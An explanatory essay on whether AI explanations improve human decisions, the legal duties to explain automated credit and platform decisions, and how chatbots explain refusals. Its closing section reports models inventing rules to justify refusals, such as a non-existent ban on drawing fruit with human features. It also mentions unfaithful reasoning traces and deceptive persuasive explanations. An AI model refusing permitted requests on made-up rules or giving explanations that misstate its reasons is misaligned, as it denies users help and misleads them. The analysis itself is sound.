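In a follow-up, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find papers on generative AI and extract the numbers, which gave them 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002), which seems to reverse the earlier result on explanations.

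This is weak evidence that the explanations caused the improvement. The analysis again compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have used better models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe the results as exploratory. The baseline is also people working without AI, so the analysis doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's answer.

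An average effect near zero can result from large effects in opposite directions. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis with 4,589 participants, Haag (2026) describes the earlier findings as inconsistent, with some studies reporting improvements and others negligible or even negative effects. Understanding the inconsistency requires looking at what people in particular experiments could do with the explanations.

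### More agreement but no better decisions

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make predictions about strangers from a table of facts. Half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o. A quarter of the participants got no explanation, and the others read one that the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person decided 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

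The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. People who read explanations tended to follow the predictions more often, although the increase was statistically significant only for the neutral style. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to produce more agreement and worse decisions, but agreement was no higher with the extreme style than with the neutral one. The extreme style made people slower to decide, which would matter to an officer with many applications to review.

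An unplanned further analysis suggests why accuracy stayed the same. People who read explanations followed more of GPT-4o's predictions, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. GPT-4o was right about seven times in ten, so accepting 5 percentage points more of both kinds would have raised people's accuracy by only 2 points, a gain that an experiment of this size could easily miss. There is no sign that the explanations helped anyone recognise an error.

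#### Arguments on both sides

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied how people judge AI answers to problems they can't solve themselves. They split people who had finished high school into five groups of 25 and gave each person eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

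| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. Compared with showing the answer alone, reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was about 21 points with traces, the same as with arguments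 on both sides. With the answer alone it was about 6 points, or nearer 8 if calculated from the share of correct judgements, which doesn't quite match the two acceptance rates.

They also claim that traces and one-sided arguments increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But this share was highest, at 47.3 per cent, for people who saw only the answer. It was 41.9 per cent with traces and 40.9 per cent with arguments on both sides. In a footnote, they attribute the high figure for the answer alone to the participants' limited knowledge.

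Arguments on both sides did lead people to accept the fewest wrong answers. This would make them preferable to traces wherever accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a 7-point difference between two groups could easily arise by chance. The paper's main text reports no significance tests.

Participants rated the one-sided arguments helpful most often (83 per cent of the time), although these arguments led them to accept the most wrong answers. They found the reasoning traces helpful only 56.5 per cent of the time. When they did, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly. When they found a trace unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6 per cent of the answers and judged 66.7 per cent correctly, because most of those answers were wrong. An unhelpful trace was therefore a useful warning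 that the answer might be wrong, but participants had little reason to trust an answer just because they found its trace helpful.

### A large gain on law-school questions

The best result for explanations comes from a small experiment. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) divided 80 students into four groups of 20 and gave them ten questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The questions require people to analyse short written arguments. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 answered each question, and the researchers chose questions so that it got six right and four wrong.

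| What students saw with the answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| The model's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who read the model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the model's score of 60 per cent. Correcting an error was harder here than in a yes-or-no task because students had to reject the model's answer and then find the right one among the remaining options.

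A 24-point difference in accuracy is unlikely to be chance, even with 20 people in each group. But the students who saw only the answers did unusually badly. They would have scored 60 per cent by accepting every answer without reading the questions, which left a lot of room for an explanation to help. The participants were science and engineering students, and the researchers did not formally test their English. Some may have found the model's explanation of a dense passage easier to follow than the passage itself.

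The evidence that explanations helped students correct errors is weaker than the evidence that they improved accuracy. The error-correction result comes from only four questions, which gave 80 decisions in each group. Students corrected 38 errors with the model's explanations and 22 with the answers alone, but four other questions might have produced a different result. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrected errors, so one of the two is probably a mistake.

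Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In an experiment with 100 students, accuracy rose from 24.6 per cent without AI to between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent with it. Adding written explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference. Students who read a language model's explanations corrected 16.2 per cent of its errors, compared with 37.5 per cent for those who saw probabilities, but the difference was not quite significant.

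In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after they saw the answer, then fell slightly to 48.8 per cent after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

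### Showing people the evidence

A fact-checker can read the documents behind a verdict as well as an explanation of it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model had judged each claim true or false, and half its verdicts were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some read an explanation of the verdict, some read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and the rest saw the verdict and a certainty score without an explanation. Everyone could open two documents that the model had used.

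Participants used 73.4 per cent of the right verdicts and 35.7 per cent of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference. People reported relying on the documents in 67.8 per cent of their decisions and on the explanations in 51.8 per cent.

The 38-point gap between right and wrong verdicts is much wider than any Palod and colleagues found. This fits the idea that people catch more errors when they can look at the evidence. But the studies used different people and tasks, and choosing to do more research is easier than declaring an answer wrong. Every group also had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents contributed to the gap.

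Evidence can mislead people too. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. A false claim with precise numbers might have convinced them.

Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) used general-knowledge questions to test the effect of sources. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim's team found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources and inconsistencies made people rely less on wrong answers. The inconsistencies may work as a warning, like DeepSeek-R1's confusing traces.

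It is less clear why sources help. Warren and colleagues describe a question-answering experiment in which listing sources reduced overreliance, although participants opened any of them only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. They suggest that people may have responded more to the sources' credibility than to their content. The experimenters had checked that the sources were accurate, but respectable links attached to a wrong answer could mislead people for the same reason.

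Danry and colleagues (2025) found that deliberately deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Readers may not be able to spot such explanations by their quality, because a deceptive explanation need not contain the confusion that served as a warning in the other experiments. Readers therefore need something outside the explanation to check it against.

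### Professionals at work

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers, and few had experience with the task. Two studies of professionals had different results.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner and colleagues studied factory workers and radiologists. Some saw only an AI's predictions, while others also saw heatmaps, which use colour to mark the parts of an image that mattered to the prediction. The heatmaps improved performance in both professions. In the factory task, the median error rate with heatmaps was a fifth of the rate without them.

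Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians a biased diagnostic model. Showing them explanations of its predictions did not protect them from its mistakes, even though clinicians might seem likely to notice when a diagnosis was made for the wrong reasons.

### Whether people can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2024) proposes a reason for these differences. It argues that an explanation improves a person's decisions only if it helps that person verify the answer. Even an accurate explanation of how the system reached its answer won't help if the person still can't tell whether the answer is right.

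This accounts for several of the results. If a heatmap points to a possible fault in a product, a factory worker can check that spot for it. For the LSAT questions, the passage on the screen contained everything needed to check the model's argument. But nobody could verify from an explanation that a particular student would pass a course. Marusich and colleagues' participants already had the facts about the student, and the explanation added only an argument that those facts supported one prediction.

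It is less clear why explanations didn't help with the visual puzzles, since everything needed to check the answer was on the screen there too. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people had to make an effort to translate a description in words into shapes and positions, whereas the LSAT questions and explanations were both in words. They acknowledge that the experiments also used different models and that the explanations may have differed in quality.

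The entrance-exam problems also fit the theory poorly. Palod and colleagues chose them because participants could not verify the answers, but people still seemed to judge slightly better with explanations. If that improvement is real, it may come from a weaker kind of checking. Someone who can't solve a physics problem may still notice that the model's reasoning contradicts itself or trails off. This works only when errors leave visible signs, and a fluent or deceptive explanation may not show any.

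Researchers risk calling an explanation "verifiable" only after seeing that it helped. A better test would keep the task, the model and the people the same, and vary only how easily people can check the answer. Warren and colleagues could have come close to this by withholding the documents from some participants.

The theory is discouraging for lending, because a loan officer can't verify in advance that an applicant will fail to repay. She can check the facts behind the recommendation, such as whether the default in the file really belongs to this applicant. An explanation that names the default could therefore help her catch a mistake in the data. It would not help her tell whether the model gives defaults too much weight, because she would need the bank's records of how similar borrowers had repaid. Her check also wouldn't expose a rationalisation, because the default could be real even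 if a programming error had caused the refusal.

### The effort of checking

People may not check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem from scratch, and when a mistake would be serious enough to justify the effort.

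Warren and colleagues' results suggest that even a little extra effort makes people less likely to open documents. Their participants could open each document with one click and without leaving the page, and 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside websites, 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked. The comparison is rough because Warren and colleagues' participants also knew that assessing the claims was their whole task.

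Explanations can also make people check less. Among participants who saw only a verdict and a certainty score, 83 per cent opened all the documents, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that read explanations. The reduced checking did no measurable harm here, and the explanations, which summarised the documents, could have saved people time. But someone who reads a summary instead of the evidence depends on the summary being right, and a busy loan officer has more reason to skip the evidence than a volunteer who has set aside half an hour.

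Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the AI's answer, which Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) call *cognitive forcing*. They found that such measures can reduce overreliance. A simple version requires the officer to record her own decision before the recommendation appears. Researchers use the same sequence to measure reliance, and in both cases it may make people stick to their first answer, which leads them to reject correct advice as well as wrong advice. In Cohen and colleagues' three-step experiment, students who were least confident in their first answer adopted a conflicting AI answer 81.8 per cent of the time, compared with 35.9 per cent for the most confident.

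### What the person already knows

Expertise should make checking easier, and Senoner and colleagues' results fit this. Vaccaro and colleagues also found in their 2026 analysis that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. But that finding concerns AI assistance in general, and they found no significant difference between types of participant in their 2024 analysis.

Palod and colleagues asked participants how well they knew each problem before showing them the AI's answer. Participants who said they knew the solution were correct 80.0 per cent of the time when they saw only the AI's answer, and 61.5 per cent of the time with arguments on both sides. An expert may not need an explanation, and a well-written argument against a right answer might even make her doubt it.

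People who thought they might solve the problem with more time seemed to benefit most. They were correct 47.4 per cent of the time with the answer alone, 61.7 per cent with a reasoning trace and 64.0 per cent with arguments on both sides. People who had no idea how to solve it improved from 46.7 per cent to between 51.2 and 58.9 per cent, depending on the explanation. These subgroups are small, and people assessed their own knowledge, so the pattern is only suggestive. It is plausible, though, because an explanation is likely to be most useful to someone who could not easily find the answer alone but knows enough to judge an argument for it.

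Jabbour and colleagues' study of clinicians shows that professional knowledge is not enough for people to benefit from explanations. A clinician who knows a great deal about pneumonia may know very little about how a diagnostic model goes wrong. Such knowledge is not always necessary either, since Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) reported that explanations improved decisions in a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival.

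### How often the system is right

The value of a person's judgement also depends on how accurate it is compared with the system's. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this in their 2024 analysis with experiments that used the same design for three tasks. In two of the tasks, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have been right more often if they had accepted all its answers.

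Across all the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, people and AI together did better than people alone when people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment. If so, explanations will have the most difficulty improving decisions when the AI outperforms a bank's staff, and those are the systems banks most want to use.

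Telling people how certain the system is may be simpler than explaining its reasons, but it doesn't always improve their decisions. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2020) in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's actual reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. Scores also don't help when the system is confidently wrong. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, which may be why students who saw the probabilities did no better than those who didn't.

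Most of these experiments used systems that were wrong in 40 or 50 per cent of cases, because researchers need enough errors to study. A bank would not use such a system. Suppose a bank's system makes the right recommendation on 950 of 1,000 applications, and a loan officer accepts 80 per cent of the right recommendations and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. She makes 785 correct decisions. If persuasive explanations raise both rates by 10 percentage points, she makes 875 correct decisions, but she also accepts 30 of the system's 50 errors instead of 25.

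Because 19 in 20 of the recommendations she sees are right, she could make 950 correct decisions by accepting every recommendation, without catching any errors. The bank would therefore learn very little from her overall accuracy. If it employs her to catch errors, it should measure how many she catches. It could occasionally add old applications for which it knows the right answer, including some with a wrong recommendation, and compare her decisions with and without explanations.

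## What laws and developers require, and what people have received

A loan officer can compare the system's recommendation with the applicant's file, but a refused applicant has only the bank's letter, and what the letter must contain depends on the law. Laws in Europe and the United States impose several duties to explain automated decisions, and these duties require different kinds of explanation. One of the most detailed rulings on them concerns a phone contract worth €10 a month.

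### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a customer's contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had rated her creditworthiness too low. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it.

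Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it claimed that trade secrecy protected everything else. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand her score. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had complied, although it had disclosed nothing more. She went to court again, and the Vienna judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the company had to tell her. The Court answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

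A customer learns little from hearing that a company used "equal weighting". Suppose the company scores four facts about each customer from 0 to 100 and offers a contract only if the average is at least 75. One customer scores 90, 80 and 85 on three of the facts but 25 on her address, so her average is 70 and she is rejected. "We weighted your data equally" is a true background account, but she can't learn from it that her address score caused the rejection, or that a score of 45 would have got her the contract.

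The Vienna court had appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose at least:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

She could have used these to recalculate her own score. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores the company had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the information was accurate.

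She had good reason to want a check. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's information was false. It included a score showing very good credit standing, while the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

#### What the Court required

The Court of Justice held that the customer has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. The explanation must be concise, easy to find and easy to understand. A company must provide it even if its system is complicated.

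Giving the customer a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard. The formula might be the most faithful account available, but the Court asked what she could do with it. The GDPR gives her the right to express her point of view and contest the decision, and she can't do either effectively unless she understands the reasons for it.

The Court was more favourable to counterfactuals. It left the decision to the Vienna judges, but said they could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The company must still say which data it used, which matters because a single counterfactual can't show that an input played no part.

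The ruling therefore requires a background account of the procedure and enough causal explanation to connect it with the customer's own result. The words "actually applied" rule out a rationalisation, however reasonable it sounds. The Court said that if the Vienna judges confirmed the mismatch between the two results, the company would have to explain it. The right to this information does not include a justification, so Dun & Bradstreet would not have to show that an address is a fair or sensible basis for refusing someone a phone contract.

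#### Secrets and checks

The Vienna court had asked whether the customer must receive enough information to check that the explanation is accurate. The Court said what the explanation must contain but did not give her a way to test it. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

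This arrangement could work well, because an authority with the formula and a list of other people's scores can make comparisons that no single customer can. Similarly, Zhou and Joachims found that records of many decisions revealed a racist model better than its explanations did. But the arrangement protects customers only if the authority has the staff and skills to check the scores.

### A right that has nothing to apply to yet

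The GDPR right concerns decisions that a company makes solely by automated means. If a loan officer makes the final decision after reading the system's recommendation, the applicant may have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act instead. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person thinks it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

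A background account would cover the system's role. "Main elements of the decision" could mean only the facts that determined the decision, which would be a causal explanation, or it could also include the officer's own reasons for thinking the refusal right. The article doesn't specify which. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

It is not obvious whether Article 86 applies now. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not postpone it. But the regulation did postpone Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Section 1 contains the rule that defines which systems are high-risk. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, that rule now starts on 2 December 2027.

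When the postponement was still a proposal, the European Commission told national governments in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) that provisions such as Article 86 might already apply but would have no practical effect, because no system counts as high-risk until Section 1 applies. The final text has the same structure, so by the same reasoning a refused loan applicant cannot yet use Article 86, even though it is in force.

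Some applicants may have to wait even longer. Under the amended Act, the rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. On a plain reading, a bank that keeps an old credit model unchanged after December 2027 would not have to give applicants an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

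### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must either state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

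The official commentary on Regulation B requires a causal explanation of a lender's decision, but not a justification. The reasons given must be the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is the age of her car. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against her.

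A lender that uses a points system still has to decide which reasons were the principal ones. The commentary accepts several methods. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or those on which she fell furthest below all applicants. Suppose she gets 20 points for income and 30 for repayment history:

| Comparison group | Average for income | Average for repayment history | Her largest shortfall |
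|---|---|---|---|
| People who just passed | 35 | 40 | Income, by 15 points |
| All applicants | 30 | 50 | Repayment history, by 20 points |

Both answers are lawful and correct. Choosing between them is the same choice of baseline that SHAP users face. The choice matters most when a model has dozens of factors because, according to the commentary, a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

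The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that issues Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it said lenders may not use an algorithm too opaque for them to give accurate, specific reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders can't tick the nearest item on the government's sample form if it doesn't reflect the real reason. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit because of where she shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history". The circulars interpret the law, and the duty to give reasons would remain without them.

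They don't specify how a lender should establish that its reasons are accurate. If a bank uses a post-hoc method to identify its principal reasons, faults in that method can make those reasons inaccurate.

#### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado regulates automated decisions well beyond credit. In May 2026 it replaced its earlier AI law with SB 26-189, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), the new law covers technology that materially influences consequential decisions. When such a decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to send them a plain-language description of the technology's role. The person can also ask to see and correct certain personal data, and to have a human reconsider the decision where that is commercially reasonable.

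Colorado's attorney general cannot enforce the law for the time being. The federal Department of Justice joined a lawsuit against the original version, and on 27 April 2026 the court approved an order that also covers the replacement. The attorney general may not investigate or prosecute violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request to suspend the law. The plaintiff can make that request until 28 days after Colorado finishes its detailed rules, which the state was still writing in autumn 2026. According to Legal 500, the order leaves the law itself valid.

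The four duties compare as follows:

| Law | What the person should receive | Kind of account | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the data used | Background account and causal explanation | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Background account, with either causes or justifications | In force, but no systems count as high-risk yet |
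| US credit law | The specific principal reasons | Causal explanation | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | A description of the technology's role | Background account | Begins January 2027, with state enforcement on hold |

A description of the technology's role might be enough for a person to ask for a human review. But an applicant whose file contains someone else's default is more likely to find the mistake from an American credit notice, because the notice has to list the default.

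### What people have received

People who use a right to an explanation often receive very little in writing. In the first half of 2017, Jef Ausloos and Pierre Dewitte sent requests for personal data to about sixty online services under the European rules that preceded the GDPR. They reported in *Shattering One-Way Mirrors* (2018) that companies mostly failed to handle the requests adequately, often because they didn't know what the law required or weren't organised to comply.

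Later cases suggest that general answers are still common. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave a consumer a score of 85.96 per cent, and a lender then rejected the consumer's loan application. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that in November 2025 an administrative court in Wiesbaden found SCHUFA's generic explanation insufficient because the agency had not explained which factors produced the score and how much each had counted. According to PwC Legal, SCHUFA has also introduced a simpler scoring model that it hopes consumers can understand, an approach closer to Rudin's remedy.

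#### Uber's drivers

Uber received the largest penalty connected with automated decisions. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the company €824,990,000 over the way it had blocked drivers' accounts. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France, and the French regulator, CNIL, worked on it. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that Uber's software suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human took part in these decisions.

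The Dutch regulator also found that Uber had violated the drivers' right to information. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), Uber had not properly told drivers that it was using automated decision-making or how the process worked. The article reports the regulator's view that telling a driver his account is closed does not meet the duty to explain the logic behind the closure.

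According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, the software flagged some drivers on suspicion of taking detours to raise the fare and others on suspicion of accepting trips they didn't mean to complete. An explanation would have given these drivers something specific to dispute, which a notice that their account is blocked does not. For example, a driver who knows which trip looked suspicious can point out that a road was closed.

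Uber rejects the decision and has appealed (Mills & Reeve, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, 2026). The company says that it has never automated a permanent removal, that most fraud suspensions were short, and that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. Reports differ on whether the case covers events from 2018 or only from 2020. The courts may therefore change the findings as well as the fine.

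An earlier Dutch fine of €10 million concerned the information Uber did provide. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023) found that the company had offered drivers its guidance notes only in English, although the complaint came from France. Even an accurate explanation is useless to people who can't read the language it is written in.

The Dutch authority has since published draft guidelines, in April 2026, on the content, timing and presentation of explanations, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). They distinguish general explanations from specific ones, which is roughly the distinction between a background account and a causal explanation. But people can use their rights only if they know about them, and in a survey for the same authority, nearly two in five Dutch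 respondents did not know they could ask for a human to intervene in an automated decision, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026).

#### Why these records say little about faithfulness

Courts and regulators in these cases mostly found that companies had explained too little. The judgment on the phone contract mentions no test of whether an explanation matched the model. The problem came to light because the explanation given to the customer indicated very good credit, which contradicted the decision to refuse the contract.

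If Dun & Bradstreet had blamed her address when the real cause was her age, nothing in its letter would have looked wrong. People who receive a convincing but false explanation have little reason to complain, so complaints will tend to be about explanations that are missing, vague or clumsy.

In the Uber case, the regulator and the company disagree about whether software alone made the permanent removals. Until a court settles that, nobody can say whether "our system removed you" would be an accurate explanation. The question of faithfulness, which is whether the suspected detours were what triggered the system, is even further from an answer.

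### Accurate reasons and unusable advice

Even a faithful explanation may not help the applicant get a loan next year. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan found that people can act on counterfactuals and American-style reasons only if certain assumptions hold, and that these assumptions often fail.

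One is that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do without altering anything else. Suppose a bank requires 60 points to approve an application. It gives 35 points for an income above £30,000 and 20 for a lower one. It also gives 30 points for at least two years in the same job and 10 for less. An applicant who has earned £28,000 in the same job for five years gets 50 points. The bank correctly tells her that an income above £30,000 would have changed the decision, because she would have had 65. She finds a new job that pays £31,000 and applies again. She now gets 35 points for income but only 10 for time in the job, so her score falls to 45.

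The bank's statement was true of its model, but it described a change in only one number, and the change she had to make in her life affected two numbers.

Barocas and colleagues also question how methods decide which change is easiest. Software can put income and savings on a common scale based on how much each varies among applicants, but this doesn't measure how hard a change is for a particular person. Earning £2,000 more may take a few extra shifts for one applicant and a new qualification for another. Changes also have effects outside the loan. For example, an applicant could reach the required income by dropping an evening course that would have led to a much better job.

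Advice can also become outdated. The applicant may spend a year clearing a debt, only to find that the bank has retrained its model and raised the standard. And with some models, improvement doesn't consistently help. If a model approves people with three credit cards but refuses those with two or five, an applicant who hears that she has too few cards could open too many and be refused again.

The bank could address this by asking about the applicant's circumstances before it advises her, but Barocas and colleagues point out that she would then have to reveal more of her private life to an institution that has just turned her down. If the bank instead chooses among the possible changes without asking, it gains influence over how she lives. It might, for instance, recommend the change that brings it the most business.

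None of the laws described above requires advice that works. The American commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. An applicant can still learn from such a notice that the lender has the wrong address on file, so it is more useful for contesting the refusal than for planning. A bank that offers advice could make it safer by testing the whole change, including the new job, and by saying how long the result will hold.

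### When an assistant refuses

Chatbots also turn people down, usually because a request looks dangerous or breaks a rule. Few of these refusals have the legal or similarly serious effects needed for European rules to apply, so the main standards are those that developers write for their own models.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, which describes how they should behave. It expects Claude to be open about declining a request, though not always to give its reasons, and not to present a deliberately weakened answer as its best. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it discusses, but by default it should still tell users what it can't help with so that they can look for help elsewhere. The constitution also says that the reasoning Claude writes before an answer should reflect the true reasoning behind its behaviour. This is a standard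 of faithfulness, and reasoning models sometimes fell far short of it in the experiments with hints.

In the first version of its Model Spec, a similar document from May 2024, OpenAI said that an ideal refusal would cite the exact rule the model was following, without guessing at the user's intentions. In practice, citing rules often sounded preachy or accusing, and models sometimes made the rules up. OpenAI gave the example of a model that claimed it wasn't allowed to draw fruit with human features, although no such rule existed. The company was then training its models to add few details and say only that they "can't" help, which leaves the user unsure whether the model lacks the ability or the permission. OpenAI admitted that it wasn't happy with this solution.

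The invented fruit rule has the form of a rationalisation, since it is a respectable reason that cannot be the official one. But training might have given the model a real tendency to refuse such pictures, in which case the rule would describe the model's behaviour accurately even though it isn't OpenAI's policy.

In *As an AI Language Model, I Cannot* (2024), Joel Wester and colleagues compared several styles of refusal and found that people rated brief, unexplained ones as more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. People generally liked refusals that steered them towards something else. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Mingqian Zheng and colleagues had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Participants responded best to general information that left out the dangerous details, which reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

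Both studies measured reactions, so they have the same weakness as other ratings, which is that a polite refusal that cites an invented rule might score well. But they suggest that many users care less about the cause of a refusal than about what help they can still get, just as a refused borrower may care most about how to qualify next time.

Developers, and to some extent banks, have a reason to hold back details. If an assistant says exactly what made it refuse, a nurse who asked about overdoses can rephrase her question and get the answer she needs, but someone with bad intentions can use the same information to disguise a harmful request. The borrowers who raise their credit limits to improve their scores exploit explanations in a similar way.

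But when an assistant does give a reason, the user can often test it, which the loan applicant cannot easily do with the bank's. If the assistant says it refused because her request named a drug, she can remove the name and ask again, several times to allow for chance. If it refuses just as often, the name was probably not the deciding factor.
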